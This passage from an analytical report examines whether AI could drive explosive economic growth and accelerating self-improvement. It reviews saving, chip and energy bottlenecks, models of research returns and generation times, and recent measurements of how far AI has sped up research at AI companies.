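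- At 30% depreciation, society has to invest 40% of output instead of 20%. The paper treats depreciation as much lower than this, although its hardware costs assume that a chip runs for three years.

Erdil and Besiroglu also tested what happens when investment takes time to become productive capital. They considered a delay of a few years most likely and found that it might reduce the growth rate to about 60% of what it would otherwise be. They thought this effect was small compared with the other uncertainties, which is fair for growth of around 30%. But in the same equations, delays matter more the faster the economy would otherwise grow. An average delay of one year lengthens a three-month doubling time to nearly seven months, and a delay of three years lengthens it to ten.

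Overall, they think explosive growth this century is about as likely as not if AI becomes able to do most or all of the tasks in the economy. They don't give odds for a doubling within months.

### Whether people would save enough

All these calculations need people to put off consumption. Someone who expects to be much richer next year has less reason to save today, so fast growth could undermine the investment it depends on. In the standard theory of saving, people are content to wait if

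return on investment = impatience + *η* × growth rate of consumption.

Impatience is the yearly return that people want just for waiting, and *η* measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value to them as they get richer. In his June essay, Hanson used 3% for impatience and 1 for *η*, which means savers would accept a doubling every three months if investments returned about 280% a year. If *η* is 2, they want about 560%, which is close to what a machine with a two-month payback time earns. They would then choose to invest about half of output, as in the example above, so that investment rate would be quite plausible if machines paid for themselves that quickly. If *η* were 10, though, the payback time would have to be about 13 days for savers to accept the same growth.

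The sacrifice would also be short. Suppose people cut their consumption from 80% of output to 50%. Their consumption would fall by more than a third at first, but with output doubling every three months, it would return to its old level after two months. If output doubled every year, the recovery would take eight months.

Automation also affects total saving because it shifts income from wages to the owners of capital, who currently save more of their income than wage earners do. Trammell and Korinek mention models in which this shift lowers saving instead, because retirees own most of the capital and want to spend it. They show that if machine productivity keeps rising at a steady rate, saving can't fall fast enough to stop growth from accelerating unless *η* rises without limit as people get richer. This is a strong answer to the claim that impatience would stop the acceleration, but it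 doesn't establish how fast growth would become.

Another doubt is whether people would want so much more output. When a population doubles, so does the number of customers, but adding AI workers adds no customers if economic statistics exclude what the AI systems consume. Erdil and Besiroglu concede that the economy would then have to provide much more per person, which may be harder than providing the same amount for more people. They reply that raising everyone in a country to the living standard of its richest residents would increase output many times over without new technology. This seems to be enough of an answer for a first doubling, since most of the world could easily use twice as many existing goods. It doesn't settle whether people could use the output from several years of sixteenfold growth.

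### Chips, energy and land

The price of adding one AI worker may not hold when adding a hundred million. In *Explosive Growth from AI*, a plain-language summary of the paper, Epoch AI acknowledges that demand could drive up the price of chips, though it also expects technical progress to bring large reductions. In the paper's equation, doubling the cost of an AI worker cuts the growth rate by 38%, for example from 30% to less than 19%.

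This could matter a lot at the start. A fifth of a year's US output would buy about 270 million AI workers at $15,000 each, more than the country's workforce. Yet Trammell and Korinek estimate that all the Nvidia chips in existence in early 2026 could run only about 10 million, even with software as efficient as the brain. The stock of chips has been doubling about every ten months, and at that pace it would take three and a half years before it could run 180 million. Until then, extra investment would mostly bid up the price of chips, and growth would depend on how fast manufacturers could make them.

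Energy poses a similar problem. Firms can use less of it by replacing their equipment, or they can switch to other sources, but mostly only over long periods. Trammell and Korinek note that estimates of the elasticity of substitution between energy and other inputs are often well below 1 in the short run and considerably higher in the long run. The short-run figure would apply to an economy that doubles every few months, so an energy shortage that would hardly affect a doubling over ten years could delay one over three months.

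Physical limits are further away. According to Erdil and Besiroglu, the sunlight reaching the Earth would allow energy use to grow about a thousandfold, and people could build on roughly a hundred times as much land as they do now. If the economy doubled every three months with no gains in efficiency, it would use up the land in about 20 months and the energy in two and a half years, so growth that fast would be possible but brief.

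Land could also slow growth before it runs out, because investment can't create more of it. Trammell and Korinek put natural resources' share of income below 5%. If that share stays at 5%, the effect is small at first, and a thousandfold increase in machines lowers output per machine by only 29%. If resources are harder to replace than a constant share implies, their share rises as they become scarce, and they eventually limit total output.

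Erdil and Besiroglu looked at how often such limits have appeared in the past. Growth has sped up about thirtyfold since the farming era, and one new bottleneck, slow population growth, has emerged in that time. From this they estimated a 40% chance that another would appear before growth speeds up tenfold. After looking at land, energy and capital individually, they lowered their estimate to a 10% to 33% chance that such a bottleneck would prevent explosive growth. They were also reassured by a calculation in which research improves technology. Growth then accelerates as long as doubling all the inputs that investment can multiply raises output by at least 60%. With a resource share of 5%, doubling those inputs would raise output by 93%.

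If technology improves at a constant rate instead, even a small resource share eventually limits growth to a multiple of that rate. In Trammell and Korinek's model, output with a 5% resource share eventually grows 20 times as fast as technology, compared with one and a half times when capital's share is a third. Technology that improves by 1% a year would then support growth of 20% a year, or a doubling about every three and a half years. Output could keep doubling every three months only if technology improved by about 14% a year, and adding machines alone would not be enough.

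## How AI that improves AI could accelerate

AI could make technology improve much faster by doing the research itself. Each improvement in AI would add to the research workforce and could bring the next improvement sooner. Progress would speed up only if the research workforce grew faster than the remaining improvements became harder to find.

### The law of research

Most models of this feedback start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

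*Ȧ* = *δ* × *L*^*λ* × *A*^(1−*β*).

*A* is the level of technology, *Ȧ* is how fast it rises, *L* is the number of researchers and *δ* is their productivity. In models of AI research, *A* usually means algorithmic efficiency, which is how much useful work AI software gets from a given amount of computing power.

The exponent *λ* accounts for duplicated effort. People who work at the same time often try the same ideas, and large teams spend time on coordination. If *λ* is 0.6, doubling the number of researchers makes progress only 52% faster. With no duplication, *λ* would be 1.

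The exponent *β* measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Researchers can find each idea only once, and in AI they have already made some of the easy gains, such as removing duplicated text from training data, as Tadepalli (2026) notes in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*. Dividing the equation by *A* gives a growth rate of *δ* × *L*^*λ* × *A*^(−*β*), which falls as *A* rises. If the number of researchers stays fixed and *β* is 0.4, each doubling of efficiency cuts the growth rate by 24%.

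### When AI does the research

If AI does all the research, the supply of labour is computing power multiplied by efficiency, or *L* = *C* × *A*. A change that lets AI run on half as much computing power lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. The equation becomes

*Ȧ* = *δ* × *C*^*λ* × *A*^(1+*λ*−*β*).

With *C* fixed, the growth rate is proportional to *A*^(*λ*−*β*). It rises as efficiency improves if *λ* is greater than *β*, that is, if *r* = *λ*/*β* is greater than 1.

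The same ratio is the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Cumulative effort is all the work done so far, and 200 people add twice as much to it in a year as 100 people do. Each doubling of the total takes twice as much new work as the one before. If efficiency more than doubles during one doubling of effort, there are more than twice as many AI researchers to work on the next, so they finish it in less time than the previous one took.

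The philosopher Toby Ord sets out this derivation in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord 2026), but uses *r* for the whole exponent, 1 + *λ* − *β*, rather than for *λ*/*β*. The two quantities are easy to confuse because both have to exceed 1 for progress to accelerate. With *λ* at 0.6 and *β* at 0.4, the exponent is 1.2 and *λ*/*β* is 1.5.

Suppose the exponent is 1.2 and the first doubling of efficiency takes four months. Each doubling raises the growth rate by a factor of 2^0.2, so the next takes 0.87 times as long.

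| Months since the start | Efficiency (start = 1) | Time for the next doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 4 months |
| 15½ | 32 | 2 months |
| 23 | about 1,000 | 1 month |
| 27 | about 33,000 | 2 weeks |
| 29 | about 1 million | 1 week |

All the doubling times add up to 4 / (1 − 0.87), or about 31 months, at which point efficiency in the model becomes infinite.

The value of *r* determines whether progress accelerates, but not how quickly. If *λ* were 0.3 and *β* were 0.2, *r* would still be 1.5, but the exponent would be 1.1 and the model would take five years to reach infinity. If *r* is below 1, progress continues, but each doubling takes longer than the last. With an exponent of 0.8, each takes 15% longer, so the tenth takes about 14 months.

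### What the infinity means

As with Roodman's curve for world output, the infinity is not a literal forecast. Ord doubts that anyone working on these models expects growth to get that far, because some limit would stop it first. An accelerating curve is still useful if it fits a large part of the rise better than equally simple alternatives. In the example above, a limit at a million times the starting efficiency would cut off only about the last two months of the curve.

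Ord mentions that the limits of silicon chips, neural networks or the available training data might stop an explosion far below the best possible AI.

It would not be strange for some measures to become infinite. If a system stops making mistakes at a kind of task, its average time between failures becomes infinite, though its success rate only rises to 100%. Ord thinks much the same is true of the time horizon published by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. A system's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the system completes successfully half the time. It could become infinite even if the system still lacked creativity or learned slowly from new experience.

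The equation models gains in efficiency, not intelligence, and Ord calls the result an efficiency explosion or a labour explosion. He thinks it may be a lower bound, since AI researchers could also work on making AI more intelligent, but nobody has a good model of that.

### Yudkowsky's case for high returns

Yudkowsky asked the same question about intelligence. He called the key quantity the "return on cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much further an AI improves when it uses its abilities to improve itself.

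One argument for low returns is that many problems in computer science need exponentially more computing power for each equal step in performance. If improvement equals the base-10 logarithm of the work done, a million units of work produces 6 units of improvement. Reinvesting those 6 units raises the total only to log(1,000,006), or about 6.000003, so the process would stall almost immediately.

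Yudkowsky replied that better brains don't seem to have become exponentially harder to find during human evolution, since getting from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* didn't take ten times as long as getting from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. He added that people have never been able to use the gains from farming, science or computers to give themselves larger brains or faster neurons. An AI could give itself the equivalent of both, so he expected its growth to be far steeper than humanity's.

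This is good evidence against the logarithmic argument, but weaker evidence for acceleration. If constant evolutionary pressure raised ability by equal amounts, *β* would be 1 in Jones's equation, and since *λ* is at most 1, *r* could not exceed 1. If it raised ability by equal percentages, *β* would be zero and the feedback would be explosive. We can't tell from fossils which is right, because nobody knows what scale to use for the difference between two hominid minds. Yudkowsky called his summary of the evolutionary record "incredibly oversimplified" and proposed formal models of the returns as the next step.

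### How large a software explosion could be

Researchers at Forethought, an organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, built such a model for software in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). The model's scenario begins when a company can replace each of its researchers with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast. Computing power stays fixed from then on.

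In the model, research requires compute for experiments as well as labour. Research input is labour^*α* × compute^(1−*α*), so a larger workforce helps less than it would if labour were the only input, and *r* becomes *λα*/*β*. The median guesses of 0.6 for *λ*, 0.5 for *α* and 0.25 for *β* give an *r* of 1.2. If research didn't require experiments, *r* would be 2.4.

The model also caps software efficiency at between a million and ten quadrillion times its starting level. As software approaches that cap, *r* falls steadily to zero. If *r* starts at 1.2, it drops below 1 after a sixth of the doublings, so in the median case progress speeds up for a while and then slows down.

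Forethought's estimate of how far training efficiency could improve is mostly guesswork. Forethought assumes that training the first such AI would take about 10,000 times as much computation as a person's lifetime of learning, which suggests that a 10,000-fold improvement is possible. The rest of the estimate comes from rough guesses about how far training could surpass the human brain's efficiency with better data and learning algorithms. The largest measured gain that Forethought mentions is a hundredfold improvement over three years.

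The simulations gave these probabilities:

| Amount of AI progress | Within one year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years' worth | about 60% | about 40% |
| At least 10 years' worth | about 20% | about 10% |

A year's worth of progress means what AI gained in a typical recent year from better software and more computing power combined. Three years of progress took AI from GPT-2 to ChatGPT, and another three took it to OpenAI's o3 model. Forethought thinks that making 30 years' worth of progress in one year would require a fundamentally new approach to AI.

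The feedback loop matters much more for the bottom row of the table than for the top row. In the median case, full automation immediately makes software progress eight times as fast. In the model, software accounts for half of recent progress, so this initial speedup alone would produce four years of progress in one year, even if the pace never rose again. Both rows apply only if AI has fully automated the research and nobody pauses to check whether the new systems are safe. They also measure capability, not economic output.

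### Three feedback loops

AI could also improve the chips it runs on. In *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) estimated how likely each of three feedback loops is to sustain accelerating progress by itself.

| Feedback loop | What AI does | Chance of sustaining acceleration alone |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Develops better algorithms, data and training methods | about 50% |
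| Chip technology | Designs better chips and ways to make them | about 65% |
| Chip production | Builds more chips and chip factories, using robots | about 80% |

The chance of acceleration is highest for production because twice as many robots can build twice as many new ones. That gives an *r* of 1, and any improvement in robot technology raises it. Scarce raw materials could lower it, but the authors note that innovation has more than made up for such scarcity in the past. In chip technology, research has historically brought large returns, though experts warn that current chip designs are approaching physical limits.

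The values of *r* add up when loops combine. If software and chip technology each had an *r* of 0.6, neither could sustain acceleration alone, but their combined *r* would be 1.2. Davidson and colleagues put the chance of acceleration at about 75% for software and chip technology together, and about 90% for all three loops. The loops could fail for the same reason, which lowers the combined chances. For example, both chip loops would weaken if additional computing power no longer made AI much more capable.

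These percentages are personal judgements from a self-described rough research note, and they leave out regulation and any other human decision to slow down. They also don't measure speed. Chip production is the most likely to accelerate, but each round of improvement involves building factories, while a software improvement can spread to every copy of an AI as soon as it is ready. The 90% figure for chip production therefore gives much less support to a transition within months than the 50% figure for software.

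### Efficiency and capability

In Jones's equation, research is a quantity that any worker can supply, so enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. Tadepalli, an economist at the research organisation GovAI, finds this implausible. He points out that the equation implies enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

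Tadepalli instead divides AI research into many tasks that all have to get done. Capability is the share of the tasks that AI can perform, and people do the rest. Efficiency is how much work AI does on its tasks with a given amount of computing power. He finds that, with no growth in the number of people or chips, progress would keep speeding up only if the returns to both capability and efficiency exceed 1.

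Rapid progress in AI's efficiency can't make up for slow progress in its capability, or vice versa. If only efficiency improves quickly, AI does a huge amount of work on the tasks it can do, but the remaining tasks are slow because people still have to do them. If only capability improves quickly, AI can do almost everything, but the same chips have to cover more tasks, so less gets done on each.

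The return to efficiency is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Tadepalli estimates that each year efficiency has risen about 2.5-fold and the research staff of leading AI companies about 2.4-fold. Measured in doublings, the return is 1.07, barely above the threshold.

He measures capability with METR's time horizon, which has doubled every 131 days since 2023. He assumes that an AI can do every task shorter than its horizon and none longer. From the lengths of METR's test tasks, he calculates that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work that remains for people. He then counts only the share of the horizon's growth that he attributes to software, a little under half, because computing power would be fixed. As the human share of the work shrinks, people can concentrate on what is left, which raises the maximum output of the whole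 research effort. The resulting return to capability is 3.45.

The calculation behind this seemingly comfortable margin assumes that AI research has the same mix of short and long tasks as a 96-task test suite. If long projects make up more of the real work, each doubling of the horizon automates less of it. If the mix is set to the low end of Tadepalli's range and his other central estimates are unchanged, the return is about 1.4, still above the threshold.

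When he varied all the estimates at random within their ranges, both returns exceeded 1 in 49% of cases. The efficiency condition held in 56% and the capability condition in 85%. He warns against reading the 49% as a probability because the data are too weak. Estimates of efficiency progress alone range from about 9% a year to more than 200%. Knowing the true rate would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether the acceleration occurs, more than knowing all the other inputs together.

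Tadepalli's 49% is close to the 50% that Davidson and colleagues give for software, but the assumptions differ. Forethought assumes full automation and converts an increase in capability into an equivalent number of extra AI workers, a kind of substitution that Tadepalli rejects. He assumes that people always keep some of the tasks, and he treats AI that surpasses the best human researchers only as more efficient. He also leaves out the computing power needed for experiments, which he considers one of the biggest potential obstacles, so his result is more optimistic in that respect.

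### Feedback comes in rounds

All these equations assume that an improvement starts speeding up research as soon as someone finds it. In practice, when an AI designs its successor, the successor can't speed up research until it has been built. Ord calls the length of one round of this loop the generation time, and shows that it changes what kinds of growth are possible.

Suppose every round takes three months. Only a finite number of rounds can happen before any given date, and each adds a finite amount, so capability can't become infinite by that date, however strong the feedback is. With three-month rounds, efficiency in the earlier example reaches about 300 times its starting level after 30 months. In the continuous version, it reaches tens of millions of times its starting level by then and becomes infinite within the next month.

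Infinite growth by a fixed date therefore requires infinitely many rounds before that date. The generation time has to shrink towards zero quickly enough for the total time to stay finite. If the *n*th round takes 12/*n* months, so that the rounds take 12, 6, 4 and 3 months, the first ten take about three years, the first hundred about five and the first thousand about seven and a half. The total grows without limit, so growth never becomes infinite by a fixed date. If the first round takes 12 months and each later round takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many rounds fit into 24 months.

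Ord states the result as a theorem. Capability becomes infinite by a finite date if and only if

- the generation times add up to a finite total, and
- the improvements add up to an infinite total.

He calls the first of these the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher's puzzles about infinitely many steps. Exceeding one condition can't make up for failing the other. A process stays finite if its rounds shorten too slowly, however large the improvement in each round. When the rounds shorten fast enough, even adding the same small amount each time makes the process infinite.

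The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described such a process in 1985. Suppose it takes two years to double the speed of computers, and AI researchers running on those computers do all the work. The next doubling takes one year because the researchers think twice as fast, and the one after that takes half a year. Infinitely many doublings would fit into four years, because 2 + 1 + ½ + … = 4. The roboticist Hans Moravec later showed that the total time can be finite even if speed doesn't double in each generation. It is enough for the *n*th generation to be *n*² times as fast as the first, but *n* times as fast is too slow.

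Solomonoff's example leaves out much of what has made computers faster. Chipmakers have needed more and more researchers and money for each improvement, and they can't put a new design into production in an arbitrarily short time. Ord uses the example because its main feature, that faster machines shorten the next round of improvement, is what infinite growth requires.

He also found that growth can accelerate forever without becoming infinite on any date. In a continuous model, this happens if *Ȧ* is proportional to *A* × log *A*, for instance, which makes efficiency grow as an exponential of an exponential. Few continuous equations behave this way, but accelerating growth always does if feedback comes in rounds that can't become arbitrarily short. A monthly growth rate that rises from 10% to 20% to 30% is therefore not evidence that capability will become infinite on some date.

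### From acceleration to a faster exponential

Ord thinks it very unlikely that the generation time could approach zero. In his examples of these loops, developing a successor to the machines that print today's most advanced chips takes decades, developing better methods of basic model training takes months, and an AI can rewrite the software tools around it in seconds. But the quick loops cover only a small part of what makes an AI good at research, and he expects them to run out of improvements soon if the underlying model stays the same.

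If the generation time reaches a floor and each round still multiplies capability by the same factor, growth becomes exponential again. Ord describes the resulting path in four phases, numbered from zero:

- Phase 0: People do all the research, and capability grows exponentially.
- Phase 1: AI takes over more of the work and shortens the rounds, so the growth rate climbs.
- Phase 2: The rounds can't get any shorter, and capability grows exponentially at a much higher rate.
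- Phase 3: Capability approaches a limit and levels off.

Only phase 1 involves acceleration. A forecaster who extended its curve would overestimate everything that followed.

Phase 2 could still be very fast. If the floor is one month and each round doubles capability, capability rises 4,096-fold in a year. If the floor is a year and each round brings a tenfold gain, capability rises only tenfold in a year. Forethought says the combined effect of software and computing power has recently been growing at about that rate. Ord points out that making research ten times as fast, with no further acceleration, would bring a decade of progress each year.

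The gain per round could also keep increasing. If successive three-month rounds multiply capability by 2, 4, 16 and 256, the doubling time of capability falls from three months to about a week and a half by the fourth round, although the generation time never changes. With a fixed generation time, Ord's theorem therefore rules out infinite capability but not doublings within weeks. Those would require ever larger gains from each round, the opposite of what we would expect if ideas get harder to find.

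Yudkowsky used the first nuclear reactor to illustrate returns on reinvestment, and it also shows how much generation time can matter. Each neutron in the reactor led on average to 1.0006 new ones, and their number doubled every two minutes. It grew that slowly only because about 0.6% of the neutrons came from delayed decays. If the prompt neutrons alone had given the same factor, the number would have doubled every tenth of a second, more than a thousand times as fast.

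*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) independently found a similar limit for AI. In its model, *R* is the ratio of how much an improvement boosts later research to how quickly further progress gets harder. Improvements build on each other only if *R* exceeds 1. However much research a company does, the additional progress from an improvement can grow at a rate of at most ln *R* divided by the length of a development cycle. With an *R* of 2 and a six-month cycle, that additional progress can double no faster than every six months. The model measures progress on a logarithmic scale, so the percentage growth of efficiency can still rise under this limit. As research gets harder, *R* eventually falls below 1 and improvements stop building on each other.

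### How long it takes to train a successor

Training a leading model from scratch took about three months in early 2025, according to Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). Software improvements can shorten training, so this doesn't set a fixed minimum for the generation time. A company can use a twofold gain in training efficiency to produce either a better model in the same time or an equally good one in half the time. Eth and Davidson (2025) relied on this possibility when they argued in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* that retraining wouldn't prevent acceleration.

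Using some of the software gains to shorten training runs slows acceleration only a little in Forethought's median case. Without retraining, software has to double about five times before the pace of progress doubles. With retraining, it has to double about six times, because the company uses one doubling to halve the length of training runs. Acceleration therefore takes about 20% longer. The delay is proportionally much larger if the pace would otherwise double with each doubling of software, since it would then take two doublings instead of one. Both calculations assume that companies can shorten training by spreading it over more chips at once.

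The delay is longer if full automation comes suddenly, before companies have had time to shorten their training runs. Forethought simulated this case, with software progress already about ten times as fast as in early 2025. The table shows how many months pass before software in the model becomes infinite.

| Software doublings needed to double the pace | No retraining | First training run takes 30 days | First training run takes 100 days |
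|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 months | 16 months | 27 months |
| 3 | 5 months | 10 months | 16 months |
| 1.5 | 1.3 months | 3.2 months | 4.6 months |

The bottom row combines very strong feedback with a faster start, and Forethought considers such values extreme. It concludes that an explosion is unlikely to finish in less than ten months if training runs still take about three months when it begins. A shorter explosion becomes much more plausible if training runs already take a month or less by then.

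Companies can also improve a model without retraining it from scratch, by giving it better tools, fine-tuning it or making it cheaper to run. Ord expects the quickest of these feedback loops to stop producing gains early, while Forethought thinks that large gains of this kind could by themselves allow a very fast takeoff in capability. Forethought's simulations with retraining leave these gains out, so the ten-month figure depends on these gains being small.

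## How strong the feedback in AI research is so far

Companies already use AI systems to help build the next ones, so researchers can try to measure how strong this feedback is. A rough calculation by Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, suggests that the feedback is getting stronger but that AI progress has not become self-sustaining. Self-sustaining progress would keep speeding up with no growth in the number of human researchers or in computing power.

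### Fifteen per cent per point

In their model, the acceleration sustains itself if

returns to research × response of research effort to capability × response of capability to algorithms > 1,

where each term is an elasticity. The returns to research are *r* from the previous section, which Cunningham and colleagues estimate, like Tadepalli, from the growth rates of algorithmic efficiency and research effort. They assume that both triple every year, so *r* is 1.

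The calculation measures capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), in which Epoch AI combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. The score rises by about 4.5 points each time training compute doubles, or about 6.5 points for each unit of the natural logarithm of compute. The calculation treats doubling algorithmic efficiency as equivalent to doubling training compute, so either one adds about 4.5 points.

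When *r* is 1, each doubling of efficiency takes twice as much research as the one before. For the next doubling to take no longer than the last, those 4.5 points have to double the company's research effort, which is about 15% per point. Claude Opus 4.8, from the AI company Anthropic, scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

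One estimate of the actual gain starts from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, when there was no clear evidence that AI sped up engineers. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and in a spring 2026 survey, Anthropic staff said AI made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is ln 4 / 16, or about 9% per point. At that rate, a 4.5-point increase raises research effort by only about half, and each doubling of efficiency takes longer than the last unless the company adds people or chips.

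### How much the answer depends on the inputs

Cunningham and colleagues say they have almost no evidence on how research effort responds to capability. The fourfold figure is self-reported, and they think it is very likely too high. It also comes from the system card (a company's description of its tests of a model) for another model, Claude Mythos Preview, and the calculation doesn't use that model's ECI score.

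Moreover, the staff estimated a gain in their own work, but research also needs computing power. One estimate cited in the paper puts researchers' salaries at about a third of the cost of training models. If labour has that weight in research, quadrupling it multiplies research effort by only 4^(1/3), or about 1.6. The gain is then about 3% per ECI point, a fifth of what the model requires.

The paper also suggests a way to estimate the response without asking staff. Older comparisons between running a better model and running more copies imply that a gain of one ECI point has the same effect as running 15% to 30% more copies. The effect on research is that percentage multiplied by the share of research spending used to run AI. For the effect to reach 15%, a company would have to spend about half of its research budget on running AI at the upper estimate. At the lower estimate, even spending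 the whole budget that way would leave the effect slightly below 15%. No company has published the share it spends on running AI.

Estimates of *r* vary because researchers disagree about how fast algorithms have improved. In 2024, Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that efficiency in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a language model, had tripled each year. Whitfill and colleagues later estimated a yearly gain of 3.5-fold for all stages together, and Ho estimated tenfold. Hans Gundlach and colleagues found that pretraining efficiency had risen 2.5-fold a year for the largest models but only 1.5-fold for small ones. The table shows what each estimate implies if research effort triples every year and the rest of the calculation stays the same.

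| Efficiency gain per year | What it covers | *r* | Research gain needed per ECI point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | Pretraining, small models | 0.4 | 42% |
| 2.5-fold | Pretraining, largest models | 0.8 | 18% |
| 3-fold | Pretraining | 1.0 | 15% |
| 3.5-fold | All stages | 1.1 | 13% |
| 10-fold | All stages | 2.1 | 7% |

A gain of 9% per point is already enough for self-sustaining acceleration only with the tenfold estimate, and a gain of 3% isn't enough with any of the five. The growth of research effort is no better known than the growth of efficiency. Staff numbers at leading companies have risen two- to threefold a year and the world's stock of AI chips about 3.3-fold, but nobody outside the companies knows how much weight to give each. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. If this has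 made research effort grow much faster than threefold a year, *r* is lower than the table suggests, unless algorithms have also improved faster.

The authors expect the gain per point to rise. They note that moving from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised research productivity far more than moving from GPT-1 to GPT-2 did. An average over 16 points could hide such a change. For instance, if the whole fourfold gain came in the last eight points, it would be 17% per point, above the threshold. They also cite Anthropic's comparison of AI and human decisions about what to do next in a research project. Claude models released in 2025 did better than the researchers half the time, and Mythos Preview did better 64% of the time.

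Even if progress exceeded the threshold, it might not stay above it. Suppose training consists of two processes that each use half of the compute, and AI makes only one of them more efficient. Making that process ten times as efficient cuts total compute by 45%, and improving it further can never bring the total cut above 50%. Some parts of training also have little room for improvement. Code that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues therefore consider "growth spurts" likely, in which AI quickly exhausts the improvements it is good at finding, and further gains then depend on progress elsewhere.

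### Whether experiments hold research back

Experimental compute is the computing power a company uses to try out research ideas. In 2024, OpenAI used about 90% of its research and development compute for experiments and other work that didn't go directly into a released model. AI systems that do research could multiply quickly while the supply of chips for their experiments did not, so the strength of the feedback depends heavily on how easily labour can replace experiments.

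The gain from extra research labour depends on how easily it can substitute for experimental compute. Suppose the two start with equal weight, and labour becomes ten times as plentiful while compute stays fixed. If the elasticity of substitution is 1, research output rises 3.2-fold and can keep rising as labour grows. If it is 0.5, output rises 1.8-fold, and even unlimited labour could only double it.

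In 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate this elasticity from how AI companies had responded to changes in the relative price of labour and compute. In the same data, labour and compute appeared to be good substitutes when they counted all research compute alike, but strong complements when they assumed that useful experiments have to grow along with the largest models. If the two are strong complements, a shortage of compute would hold research back. The second assumption matters because a company with ten times as many chips can't run more of these experiments if each one also needs ten times as many.

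Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, call these findings inconclusive. They suggest that companies give research teams random amounts of labour and compute and compare the results. A cheaper alternative is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

Gundlach and colleagues' finding raises a different problem, which concerns the compute for training the final model. If most algorithmic gains appear only in very large models, better algorithms can't replace growth in hardware. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case in which efficiency gains stop helping once they exceed the amount of training compute. With 100 units of compute, raising efficiency from 10 to 100 makes the AI ten times as capable, but raising it from 100 to 1,000 achieves nothing until the company has more chips.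 In that case, a software feedback loop with fixed hardware would stall however good its researchers were. This would also undermine the calculation of the 15% threshold, which assumes that efficiency and compute are interchangeable.

However, companies may have found algorithms that favour large models because they expected to keep building larger ones. They had little reason to look for methods that work best on a fixed number of chips. The historical pattern therefore doesn't rule out further gains that AI researchers might find if hardware stopped growing.

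### How much faster researchers work

Staff surveys are a weak basis for the other uncertain input. In trials by METR (2026), experienced open-source developers took 19% longer to finish tasks when they used early-2025 AI. In a later study, returning developers took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and new recruits took 4% less. Both later estimates are compatible with no effect, but they may also understate the speedup, because the developers and tasks that would have gained most from AI were more likely to be missing from the experiment.

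In a survey by METR (2026) in early 2026, technical workers typically said that AI made them three times as fast but raised the value of their work only 1.4- to 2-fold. They recalled a 1.3-fold gain in value for March 2025, although the trial from about that time found a slowdown among the developers it tested.

The amount of code produced is also hard to interpret. Anthropic reported that the lines of code its engineers merged per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. METR (2026) wrote in July that code output might exaggerate research gains, because AI may write longer code for the same function and engineers may use it for code too unimportant to write themselves.

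The same note estimated that overall progress would double when researchers became about 3.5 times as productive. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* gives a slightly lower estimate, that a true fourfold speed-up of all staff work would make AI progress 1.75 times as fast. Its author thought a fourfold speed-up very unlikely. Anthropic judged that Mythos Preview had sped up the company's research and development by "well short of" a factor of two, which is consistent with a much larger gain for individual researchers.

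### METR's investigation at Anthropic

A later METR investigation estimated how fast a company's models were improving, rather than how fast its staff felt they were working. Between 12 August and 29 October 2026, METR staff examined internal data at Anthropic and interviewed about 15 employees. They concluded in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that the company's models were probably improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

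Their main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the ECI. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The data include three unreleased models that finished training between July and October. Anthropic had reported 1.7 in the system card for Claude Haiku 5.5, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) attributes the difference to these newer models.

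The confidence interval doesn't capture all the uncertainty. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), other reasonable ways of analysing the data give estimates between 1.1 and 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. METR suggests that this lower figure could arise because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the acceleration, or because other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks. METR also acknowledges that Anthropic's progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow and that the index favours tasks with answers that are easy to check. But METR also saw signs that some growth rates had risen further in recent months.

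METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. Its staff guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. They thought other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before, AI would account for roughly the rise from 1.2 times to 1.9 times the old pace. But METR didn't measure the 80%, and nobody can observe how fast Anthropic would have progressed without AI.

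A new training method can speed up AI progress even if AI did nothing to discover it. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) reported strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of capability. It attributed this to reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before they answer.

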